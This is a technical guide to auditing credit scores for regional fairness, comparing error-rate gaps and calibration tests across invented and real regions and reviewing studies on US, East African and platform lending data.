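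The difference in points and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.70 cuts the TPR gap from 30 points to 10, but good borrowers in South go from 1.7 to 4.6 times as likely to be turned away as those in North. The difference in points is a better guide to how many people the gap affects, and a ratio can look alarming when both rates are tiny. The lender's plan has to state which measure its tolerance refers to.

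The regions' TPR lines can also cross, with one region having the higher TPR at strict thresholds and the lower TPR at lenient ones. In that case, the lender should report the range of thresholds over which each region has the lower TPR.

With four bands, the plotted error rates change in steps. They stay the same between 0.85 and 0.95 because nobody has a score in between. A real score has hundreds of possible values, so the lines look almost smooth, and where they are steep, a small change in the threshold can change the rates a lot. It makes sense to plot the rates for every score but judge the result only at the three to five thresholds in the plan.

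The horizontal distance between the lines shows how much the regions' thresholds would have to differ to produce similar TPRs. South's TPR at 0.70 is 87%, close to North's 85% at 0.85, so a lender could roughly equalise the two by using a lower threshold in South. Whether it should do so, and whether the law allows it, are separate questions.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to use the wrong denominator. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, an interactive guide to its research, gives the right formula for the FPR but describes it as the percentage of applicants who are granted a loan and will default. In South at the 0.85 threshold, 55 of the 1,000 applicants fit that description, or 5.5%. A reader could also take it to mean the share of approved borrowers who default, which is 55 of 500, or 11%. The FPR is 55 of the 245 applicants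 who would default, or 22%.

The choice of error rate can change which region looks worse. Among approved borrowers, 11% default in South and 9% in North, so South looks riskier. But the FPR, the share of would-be defaulters the score approves, is 22% in South and 50% in North, so North looks worse on that measure. A lender worried about losses on its loans would use the default rate among approved borrowers.

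Another mistake is to rank applicants separately in each region. Converting scores to percentiles is fine if the lender ranks everyone together. But if the analyst approves the top half of each region, the threshold is 0.95 in North and 0.85 in South, and the TPRs are 55% and 59%. The gap has slightly reversed because the two regions no longer face the same threshold.

The analyst should also confirm whether the lender approves people whose score is exactly at the threshold. This rarely matters when scores are finely graded, but it matters a great deal when they are grouped into bands. If the lender in the example approved only people above 0.85, North's TPR would fall from 85% to 55%.

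### Why a ROC curve or an AUC is not enough

Model developers often summarise a score with a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR, with one point for each threshold. The curve does not show which threshold produced each point, so someone comparing two regions' curves compares them at the same FPR, whereas applicants in the two regions face the same threshold.

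In the example, this makes the gap almost invisible. At a threshold of 0.85, South has an FPR of 22% and a TPR of 59%, while North has an FPR of 50% and a TPR of 85%. But a straight line between North's points for 0.95 and 0.85 also passes through a TPR of 59% at an FPR of 22%, so South's point lies almost exactly on North's curve. A reader would conclude that the score works about equally well in both regions, which is fair as a description of how well it ranks people within each region. But the reader would miss that the lender turns away 41% of good borrowers in South at this threshold, compared with 15% in North.

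The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the chart in one number, the share of a region's repayer-defaulter pairs that the score ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. North has 860 × 140 = 120,400 such pairs. The repayer scores higher in 75,100 of them and ties in 28,700, so the AUC is (75,100 + 14,350) / 120,400, or 0.743. In South, the repayer scores higher in 114,100 of 184,975 pairs and ties in 42,275, which gives 0.731. The TPR gap at the live threshold is 26 points, even though the AUCs differ by only 0.012, which would worry few model validators.

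The AUC can fail to reflect a gap of any size in error rates between regions because it depends only on the order of scores within a region. If a faulty data feed took 40 points off every score in South, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but many good borrowers who had scored just above 680 would fall below it. The AUC also combines every threshold, including ones no lender would use, so two regions can have quite different AUCs but similar error rates at the live threshold.

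Some researchers want a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and Hurlin and colleagues include several based on the predicted probability. These are useful for a vendor that sells one score to many lenders with different thresholds. A lender with its own threshold needs the error rates, but it should also calculate the AUC for each region, since a low AUC means the score is bad at telling good borrowers from bad ones there.

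### LMI areas and other tracts in US credit files

Meursault and colleagues drew this kind of plot for real consumers, comparing LMI tracts with all others. Their data came from the New York Fed's Consumer Credit Panel, which contains quarterly Equifax records for a random 5% of people with a credit file. They used records from 2000 to 2021 for 1% of the people in the panel. Among consumers who were up to date at the start, 14.0% in LMI tracts and 7.8% elsewhere defaulted within two years.

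They built two scores from these records. The first was a logistic regression, a simple type of model that lenders have used for decades. The second used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that builds decision trees one after another, each fitted mainly to the cases that earlier trees predicted badly. They trained each model afresh on eight successive two-year periods, as a lender would when updating its score. For each period, they began with 457 variables from the credit files and used a statistical procedure to choose roughly 100. Neither model used people's location.

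The plot has thresholds from 0 to 100 along the bottom, where each number is a percentile of the XGBoost score. The researchers had no real lender's threshold to use, so they marked the one that maximised a simple measure of profit:

Profit = TP − 4 × FP

This sets λ, the cost of a default, at 4. (By the same rule, 0.85 is the most profitable threshold in the North and South example.) At this threshold, the imaginary lender approves 90% of repayers and 29% of defaulters. It approves 91% of repayers outside LMI areas and 85% of those inside.

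The lender turns away 15% of good borrowers in LMI areas and 9% elsewhere, so a good borrower in an LMI area is about 1.7 times as likely to be refused. The overall figure of 90% largely hides this difference because only about one repayer in six in the panel lived in an LMI tract.

The gap was widest at thresholds towards the middle of the plot, as expected, since the lines meet at both ends. The FPR lines were much closer together, and the FPR was slightly higher in LMI areas, unlike in the invented example, where South had both a lower TPR and a lower FPR. In LMI areas, the lender turned away a larger share of good borrowers and still approved a slightly larger share of bad ones. A score that ranked people equally well in both kinds of area but gave lower scores in one could not have produced this result. The score must be worse at separating repayers from defaulters in LMI areas, which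 is consistent with the lower AUC that both models had there.

XGBoost predicted default more accurately than the logistic regression in both kinds of area, but a large difference in accuracy between the areas remained. Meursault and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in June 2025 with the same broad finding, that machine learning identifies creditworthy people better in every group but is still more accurate for the majority.

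The 91% and 85% from the 2022 working paper are in-sample results. The researchers calculated them from the same 2014 and 2015 data they had used to train the model, which usually makes a model look better than it would on new data.

The paper's results on later data suggest that the difference is large. Across all eight test periods, with a single threshold for everyone, true positives made up 58.6% of all consumers in LMI areas and false positives made up 2.3%. If 86% of LMI consumers repaid, as in the panel as a whole, their TPR was 58.6/86, or about 68%, well below the in-sample 85%. The 2008 financial crisis, which fell within the test periods, may explain some of the drop. The TPR gap between regions does not seem to depend on using the training data, because the logistic model had a gap of about seven points in the later periods. So there is good evidence that a gap exists, but the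 in-sample rates of 91% and 85% are probably too high for a lender to use as a benchmark.

The researchers also counted each person once per quarter, so someone who stayed in the data for two years could appear eight times. A lender checking its own decisions would normally count each application once.

The working paper's formulas are standard and more reliable than its verbal definitions. In one place it describes false negatives as defaulters whom the model mistook for non-defaulters, but those are false positives. In an example with 60 repayers and 40 defaulters, lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 raises the true positives from 40 to 50 and the false positives from 10 to 20, but the accompanying text states that the false positives fell. The formulas give a TPR that rises from 67% to 83% and an FPR that rises from 25% to 50%.

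### Urban and rural respondents in East Africa

Most of the evidence on regional error rates is from the US, where nearly every adult has some kind of credit record. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, studied Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, where many people have no credit record. They used household surveys of 23,524 people from between 2016 and 2018, and tested their model on 4,705 of them.

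The model predicted whether someone had a bank account, because the surveys did not record loan repayment. Of the respondents, 14% had an account. The researchers treat having one as a stand-in for a lender's decision to consider someone for a loan. A "positive" is therefore a person with a bank account, and a false negative is an account holder whom the model classified as not having one.

For each comparison, the study reports the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. This was 24 percentage points between urban and rural respondents and 10 points between men and women. The largest gap between Kenya and any of the other three countries was 27 points, so place mattered more than sex in this sample. The model also predicted a bank account for rural people only 31% as often as for urban people, although much of that reflects a real difference in who has one.

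Reporting only the larger gap doesn't show whether it came from the TPR or the FPR. Here it was probably the TPR, because the researchers classified people as account holders only if their predicted probability was at least 0.5, and with an outcome this uncommon, few people without accounts are likely to reach that level. But readers have to guess, and the difference matters to a lender. A gap in the TPR would mean that it is missing good customers in rural areas, while a gap in the FPR would mean that it is approving too many bad ones in towns.

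The researchers used 0.5 as their only threshold, so their results can't show whether the gap would grow or shrink at another. They acknowledge that real lenders choose thresholds based on costs and that the effect of this choice on their fairness results needs more study. Unlike the scores in the US study, their model also used country and urban or rural location as inputs, so some of the gap could come directly from the model lowering people's scores because of where they live. Survey year and country were also completely tied together in the data, so differences between countries might partly reflect when the surveys were done.

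In this study, "region" refers to a part of the model, not a geographic area. The model adds a machine-learning correction to a simple logistic regression, and the researchers divide its predictions into three "interpretability regions" according to how much of each prediction comes from the logistic regression. Kanziga and colleagues report that 66% of rural respondents and 48% of urban ones fell into the "ML-driven region", which means that the model's predictions were more often hard to explain for rural people. These percentages are not error rates, but the difference could matter to a borrower who wants to know why a lender refused them.

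## Testing whether a score means the same risk in every region

In the North and South example, the score was perfectly calibrated in both regions, but real scores rarely are. A score can be calibrated for the country as a whole even though borrowers with a predicted default rate of 10% default at a rate of 8% in one region and 14% in another. A calibration test checks for such differences.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, use a strict definition. Applied to regions, it requires that

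P(default | predicted risk = r, region = g) = r, for every r and g

Borrowers with a predicted default risk of 10% must default at a rate of 10% in every region. *Credit Access in the United States* uses a weaker condition, requiring only that people with the same score default at the same rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the predicted one.

The strict version of the test requires a predicted probability, but many lenders buy scores that come without one. These lenders can test the weaker condition instead. They can also calculate the default rate at each score across all their borrowers and use it as the prediction, but their largest region will then look well calibrated partly because it supplied most of the data.

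### Drawing a curve for each region

1. Divide the scores into bands and use the same bands in every region. Ten bands with roughly equal numbers of borrowers are a common choice.
2. For each region and band, average the predicted default probabilities. Do this separately for each region, because one region's borrowers may cluster at the risky end of a band.
3. Calculate the share of those borrowers who defaulted.
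4. Plot the observed rate against the predicted rate, with one line per region and a diagonal where the two are equal. Above the diagonal, the score understates risk. Below it, the score overstates risk.

Checking calibration only by risk band can hide inaccurate predictions. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. When they split the patients into ten equal groups, nine had predicted risks below 20%, and the average in the top group was about 40%. The model was least accurate above that level, where there were no grouped points. A lender could easily have the same problem, since most of the people it approves have a low predicted risk.

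Riley and colleagues recommend a smoothed calibration curve fitted to the individual records, with a confidence interval around it and a histogram of the predictions underneath. They add that an analyst can manipulate a plot of grouped points by changing the number of groups, which is a good reason to fix the groups in the analysis plan.

Calibration is easier to test than error rates in one respect. The TPR depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, but a lender with a cut-off of 680 can estimate how often people who score 700 repay mostly from those it approved. This works only if the lender chose among applicants with that score in the same way in every region. If staff in one region turned away the weaker applicants who scored 700, that region will look safer than it is. Below the cut-off, the lender still has to estimate the missing outcomes.

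### Putting numbers on the curve

Here are the results for an invented region called Valley, where every outcome is known:

| Predicted default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 15 | 3% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 28 | 7% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 56 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 400 | 100 | 71 | 18% | 0.7 |
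| Total | 1,700 | 170 | 170 | 10% | 1.0 |

In a second region, Coast, the actual default rate equals the predicted one in every band.

The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected defaults:

O/E = number of defaults / sum of the predicted default probabilities

In Valley's 10% band, the score predicts 400 × 0.10 = 40 defaults, but 56 borrowers default, so the ratio of actual to predicted defaults is 56/40 = 1.4. For the region as a whole, the ratio is 170/170 = 1.0, the same as in Coast. The regional ratio is good for detecting a problem that affects everyone in a region, such as a local recession. It misses Valley's problem completely because the score's errors in the lower bands and the top band cancel out.

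The calibration slope picks up errors of this kind. The analyst fits a logistic regression of actual defaults on the predictions:

logit P(default) = α + β × logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the predicted default probability and β is the slope. A perfectly calibrated score has α = 0 and β = 1. If β is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too low for safe borrowers and too high for risky ones. If it is above 1, they are too close together. In Valley β is about 0.64. (A table in the supplement to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) gives these two readings the wrong way round, so it is worth checking the plot before acting on a slope.)

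The intercept α does not measure the average error when it is estimated together with β. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* states that a value below zero suggests the model overpredicts risk overall, but Valley's α is about −0.71 even though the score predicts its total number of defaults exactly. Fixing β at 1 and estimating α again does measure the average error, and gives zero for Valley.

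The slope has the opposite weakness to the O/E ratio. Doubling everyone's predicted odds of default would leave a perfect slope of 1 unchanged. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of 40 papers reporting the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Riley and colleagues' model for the return of breast cancer had a slope of 1.10, close to ideal, but 27% more patients relapsed than it predicted. Their heart attack model had an O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of only 0.72. A regional check should therefore report both numbers beside the curve.

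Expected calibration error (ECE) combines the errors in all the bands:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed rate_b − predicted rate_b|

where n_b is the number of borrowers in band b and N is the number in the region. Valley's actual and expected defaults differ by 5, 8, 16 and 29 in the four bands, so its ECE is 58/1,700, or 3.4 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. But the ECE doesn't show whether the score is too harsh or too lenient, which is usually the first thing a lender needs to know.

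### Why small regions look worse than they are

A more serious flaw for this purpose is that ECE tends to be higher in small regions, even when the score works equally well there.

Suppose a score correctly predicts a 10% default rate and a region has 40 borrowers in that band. On average four will default, but by chance it might be two or six. Either result counts as an error of five points, and because the formula ignores the direction of errors, lucky bands never offset unlucky ones. The average size of this chance error is roughly

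√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 3.8 points for 40 borrowers and 0.4 points for 4,000. A region with 40 borrowers in each of Valley's four bands would have an ECE of about 3.4 points on average even if the score were perfect there. That is the same as the figure for Valley, where the score has a real problem.

In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) measured this bias with data from the same heart attack trial. They used the integrated calibration index, which is like ECE but uses a smoothed curve instead of bands. They built one model and tested it, unchanged, on random samples of different sizes. The average index was 13.0 per thousand with 500 patients, 7.1 with 2,000 and 4.4 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 with 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent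 error at that size was noise.

Of the four proposed corrections, global inversion removed the most bias. It multiplies the whole observed error curve by a single factor. The analyst chooses the factor so that the shrunken errors, once chance is added back, would produce the observed index. If the observed index is no higher than chance alone would produce, the corrected value is zero. With 500 patients, the correction cut the average index from 13.0 to 6.7, still too high but much closer to the 3.9 found with 32,000. It is less useful when a score is badly wrong, and it overcorrected in some simulations.

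The analyst can also square the errors. On average, the squared observed error equals the true squared error plus the sampling variance, so the analyst can estimate the variance and subtract it. In Valley's 10% band, the observed error is four points and the variance is about 0.14 × 0.86/400 = 0.0003. Subtracting this from 0.04² and taking the square root gives 3.6 points. Petersen and colleagues use a version of this called the debiased root mean square calibration error. They use as many equal-sized bands as possible, provided that each has at least ten people and the observed rate still rises steadily with the predicted rate. In their simulations, this measure was less biased than ordinary ECE and varied less from sample to sample.

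The free software in *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) calculates this measure and draws a calibration curve for each group. Although designed for medical images, it needs only a table of predictions, outcomes and group labels, so a lender could use it too. A lender with many overlapping groups might prefer a single measure that covers all of them, such as the one in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), which also allows for weighted samples.

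No correction can make up for the information missing from a small sample. Petersen and colleagues tested a model of youth reoffending in Catalonia on groups of as few as 100 people, and the results were so uncertain that they could draw almost no reliable conclusions about fairness. They recommend reporting a confidence interval for every group. For most lenders, the curve and the O/E ratio in each band, both with confidence intervals, will be more useful than any version of ECE.

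### Which errors matter for approval and which for price

A lender that only approves or refuses applicants needs the score to be accurate near its threshold. Suppose a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. Lending then breaks even at a default rate of 20%, so the lender approves the first three bands and refuses the fourth. This is correct in Coast, but in Valley borrowers in the fourth band default only 18% of the time, so the lender refuses people it could profitably lend to. The error in the 10% band doesn't change any approvals, because a default rate of 14% is still below 20%.

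Riley and colleagues make the same point about their heart attack model. It overstated the risk for patients with predictions above 30%, but doctors would probably treat high-risk and very high-risk patients the same way. The model was accurate for predictions between 5% and 10%, where a prediction could change the treatment.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) introduces cutoff calibration error, a measure designed for decisions of this kind. It is the largest difference between actual and expected defaults over any unbroken range of scores, ignoring sign, divided by the total number of borrowers. In Valley, the first three bands together have 29 more defaults than expected and the last has 29 fewer, so the result is 29/1,700, or 1.7 percentage points.

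Rossellini and colleagues prove that if this number is small, a lender using the score at any threshold can't do much better by recalibrating it in a way that keeps applicants in the same order. They also show that, unlike ECE, it can be estimated reliably when a score takes a continuous range of values. In a small region, though, the estimate is still above zero by chance, and errors far from the lender's own threshold can make it large. A lender with one fixed cut-off should first check the score bands on either side of it.

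Loan pricing depends on the whole calibration curve. Suppose a lender approves all four bands for one-year loans of equal size, recovers nothing from defaulters, and charges just enough interest to cover the defaults it expects. If p is the predicted default rate, the lender must charge p/(1 − p), which is 11% interest in the 10% band and 33% in the 25% band. In Valley, the correct interest rates would be 16% and 22%. The lender therefore undercharges the first group by 5 points and overcharges the second by 11, even though the score predicted the region's total defaults perfectly.

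### Calibration by hometown in US credit records

*Credit Access in the United States* provides the best evidence that the same score can mean different risks for people from different places. The linked records in its May 2026 version cover more than 25 million people. The researchers took people's 2016 VantageScore 4.0, which runs from 300 to 850, and checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next four years.

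These are the results for people who had a score of 650:

| Background | Fell 90 or more days behind |
|---|---|
| Grew up in a county in the bottom fifth for repayment | 55% |
| Grew up in a county in the top fifth for repayment | 43% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 54% |
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 43% |
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

The gap between the two groups of counties is 12 points, nearly as large as the 14-point gap between Black and White people. The score therefore understated the relative risk of people from places with poor repayment. (The same test gives a different impression from comparing the scores of people who later repaid equally well.)

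A lender can't use the 12-point gap to predict the gap between its own regions, mainly because "region" here means the county where someone grew up, which a lender doesn't know. The researchers estimate that exposure during childhood explains at least 52% of the differences in delinquency between hometowns, and they cite earlier work that found little effect from where adults live. Many people stay near their hometown, so grouping borrowers by current address would probably still show a gap, but migration would tend to make it smaller. The comparison is also between the top and bottom fifths of counties ranked by repayment, and regions chosen for other reasons would usually differ less.

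The outcome also differs from default on a new loan. It covers accounts people already had, and at age 30 the most common serious late payments were on debts such as phone and electricity bills that had gone to collection. Someone could fall behind on a phone bill and still pay their mortgage every month. Bakker and colleagues note that Blattner and Nelson found no calibration bias among mortgage applicants, and suggest that mortgage lenders may use other information that makes up for the score's errors.

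VantageScore predicts serious delinquency within two years, but the study uses a four-year window, so it can't show whether 55% or 43% was closer to the rate the score predicted. It tests whether a score of 650 means the same risk for everyone, which is the weaker of the two conditions.

The gaps don't seem to be specific to VantageScore. The researchers found similar results by race when they made their own prediction from the credit files, which suggests that the files lack some information relevant to repayment. This evidence is weakened, however, because their prediction used VantageScore as an input. The errors were largest for people in their early to mid-twenties, who have short credit histories. Black 25-year-olds were 23% more likely to fall behind than White 25-year-olds with the same score, and the difference narrowed by age 30. A lender that finds a gap in a region with many young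 borrowers should check whether it remains among older ones.

(The May 2026 version also puts the share of people with a serious delinquency by age 30 at 65% for Appalachia and the South and 32% for the upper Midwest, rather than 51% and 31%.)

### Using profit to look for mispriced risk

If a lender underestimates a group's risk, it will charge that group too little and earn less from it. Coots and colleagues used this idea, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, to audit 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. The platform set its prices automatically.

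The internal rate of return on a group's loans is the annual interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent. It was 7.7% for Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. If the platform had priced everyone's risk correctly and wanted the same return from every loan, the rates would have been about equal.

A difference in default rates alone isn't enough to show an error. In this sample, 13.4% of Black borrowers and 10.7% of White borrowers defaulted, but the return depends on the price they paid as well as on whether they defaulted.

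Two other explanations could produce the same pattern. First, the platform aimed for lower returns on safer loans. But its average target was higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them, so the difference in targets should have made their loans more profitable. Second, Black borrowers may have been better at shopping around and accepting only cheap offers. But the gap remained when the researchers used later applications to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for.

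Miscalibration fits the evidence better. The researchers built a stand-in for the platform's hidden score, leaving out race and gender. It clearly underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women, but it was well calibrated for men and for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected the errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667.

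The profit test can't detect every kind of unfairness. If a lender refused creditworthy minority applicants at random and charged the rest a fair price, its returns would look equal across groups. The audit also relied on inferred race and gender, and its loans came from one platform.

A lender can calculate returns by region in the same way, but it should do so within each price band as well as overall. At the prices in the Valley example, it would lose 4.4% on loans in the 10% band and earn 9.7% on those in the 25% band. Its average return in Valley would be 0.4%, so close to its target of zero that it would not suspect a problem from the average alone.

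### Checking calibration without the score

Regulators and researchers often can't see a lender's score, but they can usually see the interest rate on each loan and whether the borrower defaulted. Coots and colleagues show how to use these data instead of the score. If a lender charges more as its estimate of risk rises, two borrowers with the same interest rate should have roughly the same estimated risk. The analyst groups loans by interest rate and compares default rates within each group. Among borrowers on this platform who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men. These results matched those from the rebuilt model, making it more likely that the platform's own score had the same errors.

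An analyst could compare default rates across regions among borrowers who pay similar interest rates, say between 18% and 20%. If 10% of these borrowers default in one region and 14% in another, the lender has probably underestimated risk in the second region relative to the first. The loans should be of the same type and length and date from the same period, because each affects the interest rate.

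Interest rates can differ between regions for reasons unrelated to estimated risk, which complicates regional comparisons. Some US states cap the rates that certain lenders may charge. If a lender would charge some borrowers 30% but a state's limit is 25%, its borrowers at 25% there will include people it knows are riskier than those paying 25% elsewhere. That group will default more often even if the score is perfectly calibrated. The analyst should leave out loans priced at or near a state's cap, and ask whether the lender adjusts its prices for local competition or costs.

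## Why the two tests can disagree, and how to read them together

The score is perfectly calibrated in both North and South, but it does badly on the error-rate test because its TPR at a threshold of 0.85 is 26 percentage points lower in South.

Both results are correct, because the two tests group the same borrowers differently. To test calibration, the analyst groups borrowers by score and counts how many repaid. To find an error rate, the analyst groups them by whether they repaid and counts how many the lender approved. When repayment rates differ between regions, the regions rarely match on both tests.

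### How the base rate moves the error rates

South's TPR is lower because more of its borrowers, including those who would repay, are in the lower score bands. A formula links the base rate to the error rates. Let p be the base rate, the share of a region's N borrowers who repay. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of approved borrowers who repay. The lender approves TPR × p × N good borrowers and FPR × (1 − p) × N bad ones. Among approved borrowers, the ratio of bad to good is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

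FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In North, p is 0.86, and 730 of the 800 approved borrowers repay, so the PPV is 91.25%. The formula gives an FPR of 6.14 × 0.0959 × 0.849, or 50%, which matches the count. In South, p is 0.755 and the PPV is 89%, so the FPR is 3.08 × 0.1236 × 0.589, or 22%.

The first term, p/(1 − p), is the odds that a borrower repays, and North's odds are about twice South's. Even if the lender matched North's PPV and TPR in South, South's FPR would be 25%, half of North's.

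*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows the same effect with simulated risk scores. When the base rate rose while the threshold and AUC stayed fixed, both the PPV and the FPR rose, and the FPR was especially sensitive. A high FPR in one group can therefore mean that the group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or simply that it has a higher base rate.

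Error rates also change when the mix of applicants changes. If 500 more people from the top band applied in South, 475 of them good borrowers, South's TPR would rise from 59% to 75%, even though the lender would treat each of the original 1,000 applicants as before.

### When a score can pass both tests

Corbett-Davies and Goel summarise two proofs about the limits of any score when base rates differ between groups. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that a lender's decisions cannot produce equal error rates across groups, equal repayment rates across groups among approved applicants, and equal repayment rates across groups among refused applicants, all at once. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, which cannot be calibrated in each group while also having the same average for repayers in both groups and the same average for defaulters in both groups.

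The conflict disappears only if the regions have the same base rate or if the score predicts every outcome perfectly, so that the lender makes no mistakes in any region. A real lender is unlikely to meet either condition.

A calibrated score can produce equal error rates at some thresholds even when repayment rates differ between regions. Suppose 80% of 1,000 borrowers repay in one region and 60% of 1,000 repay in another. In the first, 650 people have a score of 92% and the rest have 57%. In the second, 550 have a score of 82% and the rest have 33%. Both regions are calibrated (apart from rounding), and a lender that approves above 80% gets a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25% in each. But the average score among repayers is 84% in the first region and 70% in the second, so Kleinberg's result still holds.

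But even a slight change in who applies would normally break such a match. In a rewrite of the earlier paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the threshold with the best consequences produces unequal false positive rates.

The PPV is no more reliable as a measure of equal treatment. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that a single threshold generally produces unequal PPVs even when the scores are the true probabilities. For example, the PPV is 91.25% in North and 89% in South. An analyst who saw only those figures might wrongly conclude that the score understates risk in South.

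### An identity that links the two gaps

The impossibility results cover only scores that are perfect on each measure, and real scores never are. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for how far a score falls short on each. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the whole population, even if it is badly calibrated within regions. For North and South, it is

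w₁ × (repayer gap) + w₀ × (defaulter gap) + calibration gap = MSE × (N₁ − N₀)

The repayer gap is North's average predicted repayment rate minus South's, among people who repaid. The defaulter gap is the same difference among people who defaulted. The calibration gap adds up the differences in actual repayment rates between the regions at each score, and counts a score more heavily if many people from both regions have it. The weights w₁ and w₀ are each larger when their outcome is common and both regions are well represented in it.

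On the right, MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted). N₁ is North's share of all repayers, and N₀ is its share of all defaulters.

In the example, the MSE is 0.133. North has 53% of the repayers and 36% of the defaulters, so the right side comes to 0.0225, which Elzayn and Goldin call the "total unfairness budget". On the left side, the calibration gap is zero because the score is perfectly calibrated, so the whole 0.0225 comes from score differences between the regions among people with the same outcome. Repayers' scores average 88% in North and 79% in South, which contributes 0.0180. Defaulters' scores average 76% in North and 66% in South, which contributes 0.0045.

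A second version of the identity applies to decisions at a single threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, about three-quarters of the budget comes from the gaps in TPR and FPR. The rest comes from differences in how often approved borrowers repay and how often refused borrowers would have repaid.

The identity is useful for judging a proposed fix. If a vendor closes the gap in average scores between good borrowers in different regions without making the score more accurate, a gap must open elsewhere, either in calibration or among defaulters. Only making the score more accurate shrinks the total. Elzayn and Goldin tested several standard fairness tools on public datasets, including one on German credit, and found that reducing one kind of gap tended to widen another, and that the total grew where the tools also reduced accuracy.

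In the sum, a gap that favours North at low scores can cancel one that favours South at high scores, so a lender still has to look at each part separately.

### A calibrated score can still redline

Calibration is also easy to achieve with a very bad score. Suppose 90% of borrowers repay in one region and 75% in another. A lender ignores credit records, gives each applicant their region's repayment rate as a score, and approves anyone who scores above 80%.

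| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment | 90% | 75% |
| Actual repayment | 90% | 75% |
| TPR | 100% | 0% |
| FPR | 100% | 0% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both regions, but the lender approves every bad borrower in the first and refuses every good borrower in the second. In South, where the base rate is close to the second region's, a score based on individual records let the lender approve 59% of good borrowers.

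In an example adapted from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Within each ZIP code, Black and White applicants default at about the same rate, but Black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes with higher default rates. The bank scores people by ZIP code alone, so Black and White applicants with the same score default at the same rate. The score is therefore calibrated by race, but the bank can still use it to refuse nearly all Black applicants. The bank loses profit by doing this, because many of them would have repaid. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods. A careless developer could produce the same pattern by accident by leaving out useful information.

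The problem is immediately visible in error rates by region but not in calibration curves. A sound score can also produce a large gap in error rates between regions, so the analyst needs a way to tell the two cases apart. The best clue is that the TPR and FPR are equal within each region, which means the score does not separate good borrowers from bad ones there. The AUC within each region is 0.5, no better than chance, whereas in North and South it was above 0.7.

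### Thin files and noisy scores

A more common problem is a score that uses individual records but has too little information in some regions. A thin credit file, with few accounts or a short history, gives the model less evidence about how someone will behave.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the effect among US mortgage applicants, using TransUnion credit records from 2009 to 2017. They tested VantageScore 3.0, an older version of the score in *Credit Access in the United States*. To include rejected applicants, they looked at whether people fell 90 days behind on other loans in the two years after applying. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

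Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the weakness came from the model or the data. They built their own models from up to 219 credit-file variables, and these had the same weakness. Training a separate model for each group made almost no difference, and neither did giving the smaller group more weight. Differences in the files, such as few accounts, short histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no default on file. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of those people may have missed payments to lenders that do not report to the bureaus, and that default may be inherently harder to predict in some groups.

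A lender that finds a low AUC in one region should therefore not expect a more complex model to close the gap. In the US data on LMI areas, XGBoost improved accuracy everywhere, but the gap remained. Better records could help more. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for every group cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. However, they inferred race from names and addresses and did not compare regions as such, so a lender can't assume its own gap has the same cause.

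Noise can also make a score look miscalibrated even when the score has no built-in bias against anyone. Suppose everyone has a true score, the one they would get from a complete file, and their actual score is that plus a random error. True scores average 700 in one region and 640 in another, and random error accounts for a fifth of the variation in actual scores within each region. If true scores and errors follow bell curves, the best guess of someone's true score is four-fifths of the way from their region's average to their actual score. For someone who scores 680, that is 684 in the first region and 672 in the second.

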